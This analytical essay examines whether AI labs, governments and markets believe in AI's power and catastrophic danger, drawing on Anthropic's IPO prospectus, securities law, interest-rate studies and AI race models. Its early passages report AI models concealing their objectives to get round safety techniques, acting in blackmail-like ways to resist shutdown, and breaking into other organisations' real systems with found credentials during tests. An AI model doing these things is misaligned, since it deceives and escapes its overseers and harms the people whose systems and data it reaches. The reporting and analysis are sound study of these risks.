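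A few weeks earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at Anthropic, had been much blunter. The State of AI, a news site, quoted him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that within ten years at more than one in ten, and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The prospectus refers to concerns raised by somebody within the organisation, where Hubinger had said "we".

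Anthropic is more direct about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It warns that they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and mentions self-preserving behaviour as one possible cause. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce the company's ability to measure their alignment. These models also write a growing share of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to detect it.

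Some of these warnings describe things that have already happened. Mills notes that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, some of which involved resisting shutdown. During cybersecurity tests, four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

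Anthropic warns that no single insurer could cover the losses from a catastrophic incident, and possibly the whole insurance industry couldn't either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money, and that more safety testing could hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Mills quotes an admission that capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test safety measures for them.

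The filing presents all of this as a possible cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company counts shareholders' potential losses from AI but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. The law largely requires a prospectus to be written this way. But it means Anthropic presents itself to investors rather like Lab C in the earlier table, which counted only the value of its own business as a potential loss.

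These warnings did not deter buyers. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that the shares sold at $83 in November, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Will Hobbs, an investment manager who thought the price was too high, worried about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could fend off competitors, not about human extinction. Investors may still have believed the extinction warning, since the prospect of extinction gives a buyer no financial reason to pay less for a share.

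### Why the law rewards over-disclosure

American securities law penalises companies much more for omitting a risk than for overstating one. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates an important fact or misleads by omitting one, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A company that lists a risk which never materialises has very little to fear. Wang (2026) explains in a Reuters report on SpaceX that risk factors are compulsory and also shield companies from later liability. Renée Jones, a former director of the SEC division that oversees such filings, told The Information that the strict rules make managers, underwriters and lawyers very cautious about what they disclose.

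The law also helps explain the mixture of bluntness and evasion. Courts have let investors sue over risk factors that described something as hypothetical when it had already happened, so Anthropic had a strong reason to report the break-ins. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for a statement of opinion in such a filing if it doesn't sincerely hold the opinion, or if it omits facts that undercut the opinion's basis. If Anthropic had written that it believed there was a 15% chance of catastrophe, lawyers could have searched its executives' emails for signs that they believed otherwise, whereas "Concerns have been raised" is true whatever the executives think.

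The filing is strong evidence about incidents but weak evidence about beliefs. Even a lab that doubted the danger would have had strong reason to include the sentence about extinction if it had Anthropic's public record, because investors could otherwise have asked why the chief executive mentioned the risk in interviews but not to them.

Anthropic lists its public statements about AI as a risk, warning that they "may be used against us in litigation". The statements are less convincing as costly signals than they first appear, because this legal risk weighs more on a company that believes its warnings than on one that doubts them. A company that expects its products to cause a disaster also expects to have its statements used against it in court, while a company that expects no disaster can talk about one without much worry.

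The law can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, published its own prospectus that spring under the same law. A passage on AI regulation mentions privacy, deepfakes, an "Unhinged" voice mode and investigations into sexualised images. Another, on harmful output, mentions hallucinations, misinformation, cyberattacks and threats to people's safety. Neither mentions extinction or loss of human control. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors in the prospectus, which runs to more than 250 pages. Musk's warnings about AI are as well known as Amodei's, so his investors could ask the same awkward question. Either SpaceX's lawyers judged the danger too remote to mention or, more likely, the filings differ because Anthropic wants people to think of it as careful.

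Suppose a lab that believes in catastrophic risk would include such a sentence with probability 0.95, and a lab that doubts the risk but has a reputation for caution would include it with probability 0.7 (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which raises an observer's probability that the lab believes in the risk from 30% to 37%. SpaceX's omission is equally weak evidence about the beliefs of Musk, who had been warning about AI for more than a decade.

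OpenAI's filing would make a better comparison, but the company submitted its draft confidentially in June, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

### Are the warnings hype, or a bid for regulation?

Serazio complains that warnings of doom are advertising. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), add that people who predict paradise or extinction both assume the technology will be immensely powerful. Ortutay comes close to this view when she writes that the combination of enormous risk and potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. Zitelmann, in *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, observes that every prospectus serves as marketing as well as legal protection, so even the risk section deserves some suspicion.

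The other accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies use public fear to obtain rules that keep competitors out. Andreessen borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle about laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal drink. Andreessen compares sincere campaigners to the Baptists, and chief executives who would gain from a closed market to the bootleggers. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open-source models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

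Defenders of the companies reply that researchers with nothing to sell report similar fears. The largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% put it at 10% or more, and 10% is the bottom of Amodei's range. If four in ten such researchers hold that view, an observer could reasonably assume a roughly 40% chance that a lab leader holds it too, before considering anything the leader has said.

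The survey has weaknesses, since only about 15% of the people invited replied and many AI researchers work for technology companies or hope to. People with a record of accurate forecasting have also been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) put it at about 0.4%. A sincere, informed person might therefore hold almost any estimate from well under 1% to above 10%. The surveys show that people can be this worried without having AI to sell, but not whether a particular person selling AI is sincere.

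The warnings are also older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually, and Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. So the companies did not invent the fear to sell chatbots. They could still have found it useful, and an executive who was sincere in 2015 may now be repeating himself out of habit.

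A third reply is that most large technology firms play the danger down. If frightening people helped sell software, Nvidia and Meta would presumably have tried it. This is a good argument against the claim that warning of catastrophe is profitable for the industry as a whole. It works less well for Anthropic, which, as Ortutay notes, courts business customers by emphasising safety. That can be profitable for one company because its rivals don't do the same.

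Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of whether talk of extinction is mainly a way to excite investors, because the company wrote it to sell them shares. The prospectus plays the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer who takes the danger very seriously, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He also thinks it understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers may be partly responsible, but a company that thought talk of extinction attracted investment would be unlikely to let them tone it down this far. The prospectus therefore fits poorly with the simple version of the hype theory, though the warnings could still be hype aimed at recruits and customers, while investors hear mostly about cures and economic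 growth.

If the capture theory is right, a company that warns loudly will also support strict rules. Critics in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, allege nearly the reverse. They say Anthropic opposed independent agencies, mandatory safety plans and enforcement before harm occurs, while keeping up an image of supporting robust oversight. If they are right, Sacks is wrong about those particular rules. Sacks and the critics could both still be partly right if Anthropic wants rules that would burden a newcomer but not slow Anthropic down. Checking this would require reading the bills Anthropic supported rather than its warnings.

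## Telling belief in AI's power from belief in its danger

Spending is harder to fake than a warning, but most of what AI companies buy shows only that they expect AI to be powerful. An actor believes in AI's power if it expects AI to become very capable and valuable, and in AI's danger if it thinks AI may cause a catastrophe. The two beliefs are easy to confuse because an AI able to wipe out humanity would presumably have to be very capable. But an actor can hold either belief without the other, and each combination predicts different conduct.

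| | Doubts the danger | Believes in the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to be powerful | Builds as fast as money allows, guards its models as trade secrets, opposes rules that would slow it down | Refuses to build, or builds and pays for precautions that no customer wants |
| Doubts AI's power | Treats AI as ordinary software with an ordinary budget | Builds little, and campaigns against careless uses of AI |

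Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI will be powerful and could be catastrophically dangerous. Marc Andreessen also expects it to be powerful but doesn't think it will cause a catastrophe. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think the industry's claims are mostly a con, and they doubt both the power and the catastrophic danger. Fewer people doubt AI's power but fear a catastrophe, though someone could expect AI to disappoint as a business and still fear what happens when an army connects an unreliable system to its nuclear forces.

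The top right cell covers two very different kinds of conduct, because some people who fear AI refuse to build it and others build it anyway. Those who refuse mostly don't run frontier labs, so the worried people an observer finds there are mostly those who decided to build. From outside, they look a lot like their unworried competitors.

### Evidence of belief in power

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent about $380 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from such spending what the companies must expect. They put the spending at $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, or about 19% of private fixed investment in the United States, according to a summary in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. In their model, spending on this scale makes sense if the companies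 expect jumps in productivity that would raise average economic growth from 2% a year to 7%. The model leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that each company is spending because the others are.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power are the most striking example from a single lab. Press estimates of the total in its October prospectus ranged from about $550 billion to Mowshowitz's "roughly $800b". By 10 November the company had put it at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

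The total is less astonishing when spread over time. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier and equivalent to about $68 billion a year. The contracts average about $106 billion a year until the end of 2030, so revenue would have to rise by a little over half to cover them, before any other costs. A manager who expected AI to be a very good business, and nothing stranger, could have signed most of them.

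The earlier contracts took more confidence in future growth. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic signed contracts for $417 billion at the end of 2025, months after a quarter in which it earned $1.4 billion. In December 2025, Amodei said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. If so, he expected much more growth than the contracts required.

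Valuations reflect what investors believe, rather than what labs believe. On its first day of trading, Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By mid-afternoon the shares had fallen 17% from their peak, but nobody suggested that the odds of human survival had changed.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show formally why fear of extinction should not affect the choice between shares and bonds. Take two assets, A and B, that pay on the same future date. Let M be the value that investors today place on a dollar in each possible future. Then

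price of A / price of B = E[M × A | M > 0] / E[M × B | M > 0]

where E means the average over possible futures and the bar means "counting only futures where". M is zero in any future where everyone is dead, so those futures disappear from both halves of the fraction. Suppose investors come to expect a 20% chance of extinction by 2040 and change no other belief. A share and a bond that pay out that year both lose a fifth of their value, and the share still buys as many bonds as before.

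Anthropic's plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, looks more promising as a test because the company calls the plan dangerous. Mowshowitz reads it as the core of the business plan in the prospectus, which says Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. According to Rijo, the company told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

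Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI fully building itself could bring enormous good but might also make humans more likely to lose control. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* quotes a blunter passage, in which models' unintended goals keep "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

A lab that doubted this danger would pursue the plan eagerly, but one that believed in it might also pursue the plan if it expected a less careful rival to get there first. The plan is therefore at best weak evidence that Anthropic isn't worried. It is strong evidence that Anthropic expects AI to be powerful, since a company that thought models were about to stop improving would not stake its business on them. Investors who put $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build a system as smart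 as "50,000 PhDs", may never have thought about the danger.

### Chip export controls

Governments also show by their actions that they expect AI to matter. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It cited China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. The controls were expensive, mainly for companies such as Nvidia, which wrote off $4.5 billion after a further restriction in 2025.

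A government would have good reason to keep advanced AI chips from a military rival whether or not it feared losing control of AI. If it did, it might hope that a longer lead would give its own labs time to be careful. The 2022 US export controls limited who could have the chips. A government that feared the technology itself would also want to limit what its own companies did with them, but the rules placed no ceiling on how large a model an American lab could train.

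Loosening the controls is also ambiguous evidence. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. A government that thought the chips would decide the balance of world power, or human survival, would probably not make that offer. But an official who believed strongly in AI's power could still have supported the deal because, as defenders of such sales argue, they keep China dependent on American technology.

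### Advertisements and rented chips

Some of what labs do suggests that they don't expect AI to be so powerful. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app with an endless feed of AI-generated videos. In January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, although in 2024 Altman had called advertising a last resort. Some argue that a company that expected to build a superintelligence within a few years would put its effort into more important work than selling advertising.

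The obvious reply is that labs need the money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes fixed sums for computing, in some contracts even for capacity it doesn't use, while its customers can leave at any time. The company went from a profit to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, partly because it spent $5.0 billion on computing at short notice. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, adds that labs going public must keep offering better models to justify their valuations. A lab that believed superintelligence was close would need revenue at least as much as one that didn't, because it would want to buy more chips.

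Suppose a lab that believes in AI's power would sell advertisements with probability 0.7, and a lab that doubts it would do so with probability 0.9 (both numbers are invented). An observer who is 60% confident that a lab believes in AI's power should then lower that estimate to 54% on seeing the lab sell advertisements. The observer would learn almost nothing about whether the lab fears a catastrophe.

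How labs use scarce chips is better evidence, because money can't always replace them quickly. Between May and October 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini. Renting those chips to a competitor would be a strange choice if Musk expected them to turn his own model into a superintelligence before 2030. Google has similar contracts with Anthropic worth about $121.3 billion, but it owns part of Anthropic, so it gains if either Anthropic or its own lab succeeds. SpaceX may simply have had more chips than its researchers could use. Even so, these deals are stronger evidence against belief in AI's power than an advertisement is, and they are hard to reconcile with Musk's estimate that AI has a 10% or 20% chance of ending in disaster.

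### The interest-rate test

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. Fear of extinction therefore makes data centres and government bonds both less attractive than spending the money now, but it doesn't make data centres a worse investment than bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used the idea that such fear reduces saving to look for signs of belief in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

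Their measure is the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years would like to spend some of that wealth today, so they save less and borrow more. Lenders become scarce and rates rise. People who expect extinction also save less, since there will be nobody to enjoy the savings, and rates rise again. In the simplest model the real rate, r, is

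r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, and a yearly risk of extinction raises it. The paper sets σ at 1 and ρ at 1%. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, while growth of 30%, the paper's figure for successful transformative AI, gives 31%.

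With the same settings, very different expectations can produce the same rate.

| Expected growth per year | Expected chance of extinction per year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 2% |
| 4% | 0 | 5% |
| 2.5% | about 1.5% | 5% |
| 1% | about 3% | 5% |

An observer who saw rates rise from 2% to 5% could not tell whether investors expected a boom or the end of the world. The test is more useful when rates stay low, because a low rate counts against both expectations. In an earlier version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing in March 2026 why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had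 not shown up in rates. Whether high or low, rates reflect the beliefs of bond traders, few of whom run AI labs.

The paper also tested the link between growth and interest rates on historical data, using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. But the data included no country where people expected 30% growth or extinction.

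### Objections to the test

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a related exception, which they take from the economist Philip Trammell. If AI keeps inventing desirable new products, an extra dollar may be worth as much to a rich person in the future as to a poorer person today, and nobody would have a reason to spend early. Expected growth would then not affect interest rates, but expected extinction would still raise them. If this is right, a rise in rates would be a sign of belief in danger alone, which the original test could not provide.

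Uncertainty also lowers the rate, because people who fear a bad outcome save in case it happens. When σ is 1, the paper's formula for uncertain growth subtracts half the variance of growth from the rate. In an extreme case, investors might expect growth of 5% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The variance would be 0.09, so the rate would be 1% + 5% − 4.5%, or 1.5%, which is lower than in a world with steady growth of 1% and no transformative AI.

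Critics also doubt that people would respond to looming extinction by borrowing and spending. Some might keep saving for the futures in which they survive, since those are the only ones where savings matter. This seems right about many households, but Chow and colleagues argue that interest rates would still rise if investors saw the danger and ordinary consumers didn't.

The distribution of AI's gains could push interest rates up or down. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that people might compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which could raise rates even if nobody feared extinction. In a later model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarised, Maresca found that the rate on safe assets could fall to nearly zero while growth rose from 2% to 11%. A low rate is therefore weaker evidence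 against transformative AI than it seemed in 2023.

### How bonds react to new models

Andrews and Farboodi avoided some of these difficulties by studying changes in interest rates instead of their level. They looked at American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simple theory, if investors expected either a boom or a catastrophe, yields (the returns buyers receive on bonds) should have risen on signs of faster progress.

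Bond yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. Excluding up to three releases at a time did not change the pattern.

On the simplest reading, the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An "extreme outcome" means either extinction or a world so rich that everyone can have whatever they want. An extra dollar would be worthless in both, so even a study designed to detect beliefs about transformative AI can't tell them apart.

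Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer the more optimistic explanation that faster growth makes government debt safer by raising tax revenue much more than public spending. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American debt, so good news about AI could lower yields. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes the changes in yields even harder to interpret. According to Andrews and Farboodi, yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Investors may have feared what people would do with the open models, or may have expected cheap models to speed up growth.

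Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The studies suggest that bond investors take AI's power seriously, but they are poor evidence of what investors think about its danger.

### Acts that track danger

Better evidence would come from acts that make sense only to someone who expects harm. A lab has reason to spend on securing its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, whether or not it expects harm, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A lab that doubted the danger would still pay to keep out competitors and criminals. If it thought the weights were worth trillions of dollars, it would pay to keep out foreign spies as well.

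A lab's security measures are evidence of worry only when they go beyond what its business needs. For example, a lab would protect little revenue by guarding an old model at full expense after competitors had released equally good ones for anyone to download. The same is true of paying for controls to stop a model from copying its own weights to another computer.

Giving up a profitable capability can be even more revealing. A lab could remove virology from its training data and lose pharmaceutical customers, or keep its models reasoning in readable English when a cheaper method would hide it. Holding back a finished model can count too, if the lab had enough chips to run it for customers. A lab that doubted the danger might still do any of these things to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, so an observer would have to consider what such a lab stood to gain.

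Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. A lab that expected AI to be powerful would give up a great deal by stopping. A company that thought AI had reached its limits might stop just to save money. Restraint is therefore much better evidence of worry when the actor has already shown that it believes in AI's power.

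### Anthropic in the grid

Suppose an observer starts with the probabilities in the first column below. The observer thinks a company that expects AI to be powerful would sign computing contracts like Anthropic's with probability 0.5, whether or not it was worried about the danger, and a company that doubted AI's power would sign them with probability 0.1. Now suppose Anthropic also stopped using AI to build successor systems for a year while its rivals carried on. The observer thinks a worried believer in AI's power would do this with probability 0.2 and an unworried one with probability 0.02. A company that doubted AI's power would do it with probability 0.2, because it would expect to lose little. All these numbers are invented.

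| What the company believes | At the start | After the contracts | After the contracts and the halt | After the halt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and dangerous | 30% | 44% | 73% | 41% |
| Powerful, not dangerous | 30% | 44% | 7% | 4% |
| Dangerous, not powerful | 10% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Neither | 30% | 9% | 15% | 41% |
| Total who believe in the danger | 40% | 47% | 78% | 55% |

The contracts raise the chance that the company believes in AI's power from 60% to 88%. They also raise the chance that it believes in the danger from 40% to 47%, but only because this observer assumed from the start that people who expect powerful AI are more likely to fear it. A company that expects powerful AI is still as likely to be worried as not. The halt helps distinguish the two cases, and would leave the observer 78% confident that the company was worried. If the company had never signed the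 contracts, the same halt would leave the observer 55% confident.

Anthropic has signed the contracts but has not halted. In June 2026 it called for an industry-wide pause, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it will not slow down on its own. Anthropic gives up much less by calling for everyone to stop than it would by stopping, so the call should raise the observer's estimate only a little above 47%.

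## Why racing to build AI fits both high and low estimates of risk

A lab that fears a catastrophe can keep building without contradicting itself, because its choice depends on how much its own work changes the danger rather than on how great the danger is. Let q₀ be the chance of catastrophe that the lab expects if it stays out, q₁ the chance if it builds, and L its loss from a catastrophe. Let G be what it expects to gain from building, after allowing for the chance that nobody survives to enjoy it. The lab builds when

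G > (q₁ − q₀) × L

In the next table, four invented labs each stand to gain $10 billion by building and to lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe.

| What the lab believes | Risk if it stays out | Risk if it builds | Expected loss from its entry | Net value of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is harmless | 0% | 0% | 0 | +$10 billion |
| It would be more careful than its rivals | 20% | 19% | −$10 billion | +$20 billion |
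| It would make things slightly worse | 20% | 20.5% | $5 billion | +$5 billion |
| Nobody else is able to build this AI | 0% | 2% | $20 billion | −$10 billion |

The lab that thinks AI is harmless builds it, and so do both labs that expect about a one-in-five chance of disaster. The only lab that stays out puts the risk at 2%, but its own entry would cause all of that risk. Even an observer who knew G and L could infer only that a lab that builds thinks its entry would add less than one percentage point of risk.

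These labs count only their own losses. For a founder who cared equally about everyone alive, half a percentage point of extinction risk would mean about 40 million deaths on average, and $10 billion would be far too little to make up for it. To justify joining the race, such a founder would have to believe either that joining makes the world safer or that AI will do an enormous amount of good.

A lab can do this calculation correctly and still join a disastrous race. Suppose the first lab to build brings an 18% risk and four more labs add half a point each, making 20%. Each of the five correctly calculates that dropping out alone would cost it $10 billion and lower the risk by only half a point, a reduction it values at $5 billion. If all five stopped, each would give up $10 billion but avoid an expected loss of $200 billion. A lab that believed these figures would keep building, but it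 would badly want an agreement that all five stop.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

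Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

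s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, they choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
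| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak gives up safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader gives up safety if the runner-up is close behind. Real labs are probably closest to the last column, since they publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products.

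Adding rivals usually raises the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal (a high μ). With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. If μ and enmity are both low, publishing every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

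All the teams in the model understand the danger perfectly. Five teams with an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities knowingly accept a 60% chance of disaster. An observer who concluded from their few precautions that they didn't believe in the risk would be wrong. Halving their enmity cuts the risk to 20% without changing their understanding of how safety works.

In the model, teams cannot stay out of the race or negotiate. Few lab leaders can really believe that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, though governments might believe this about a rival government's success.

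### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of a government that races while believing in the danger. In this example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. It expects a 10% chance of losing control of the system and threatening human survival. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one instead. China would either lose control or dominate the United States, and the American government considers those outcomes equally bad. A government that puts its own survival first therefore builds the system, because holding back carries the greater risk.

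They go on to argue that racing is still a mistake. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage great enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and that governments know this. But if China knew this, it would have reason to steal the model or to attack American data centres before the work was finished. A system that could overpower every army would also be catastrophic if its owner lost control of it. Gaining such a lead would probably require very rapid progress, leaving little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the government kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

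A government that accepts all this would rather nobody built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race whatever the other did. With payoffs based on theirs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 50%. A state may therefore race because it doesn't trust its rival, even if it fears superintelligence a great deal.

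*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on this argument and adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The argument is about what a consistent government ought to believe, and real officials may not be consistent. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If Bessent meant it literally, he already accepts the premise from which Katzke and Futerman derive the danger. But he may not have drawn their conclusion from it, or he may have meant only that AI matters a great deal to the economy and the armed forces. A government that expects AI to bring a large but ordinary advantage avoids the trap. Katzke and Futerman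 noted in 2024 that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China rather than superintelligence in particular.

They also take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument that it would be terrible is stronger than their argument that it would be likely, since an official could expect very fast progress and still trust the engineers to keep control.

### Reasons to race other than disbelief

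The most common defence of building a dangerous technology is that someone worse would otherwise build it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Altman made a similar case against Google in his 2015 email to Musk. Both are claiming that q₁ is lower than q₀, as in the table's 19% case.

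The industry's history gives some reason to doubt them. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders started a rival the next year, partly because they didn't want Google to build advanced AI first. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both Google and OpenAI. Each new lab may have been more careful than the ones it was meant to improve on, but each also added a competitor, which usually raises the danger in the race model.

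Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders were warning about AI before their companies existed. Someone who feared AI before founding a lab is more likely to be racing reluctantly than someone who became worried at the same time as regulators. But years of running a lab could have changed what such a founder cares about.

A second defence is that only labs at the frontier have influence. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals compete with it on safety. He also thinks safety research needs advanced models. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers with the models of that time was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. On this view, a lab has to build dangerous systems to learn how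 to make them safe. That is at least partly true, but it doesn't explain why so many labs need to do it at once.

Investors may also leave leaders with little choice. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Frontier labs have to make a profit on that investment, while customers can switch to cheaper models that anyone can download. Under such pressure, a worried chief executive might act the same way as an unworried one. But the labs chose to raise the money, so the pressure explains their current pace better than it explains why they joined the race. It also doesn't explain Musk's behavior well, because he controls his own company.

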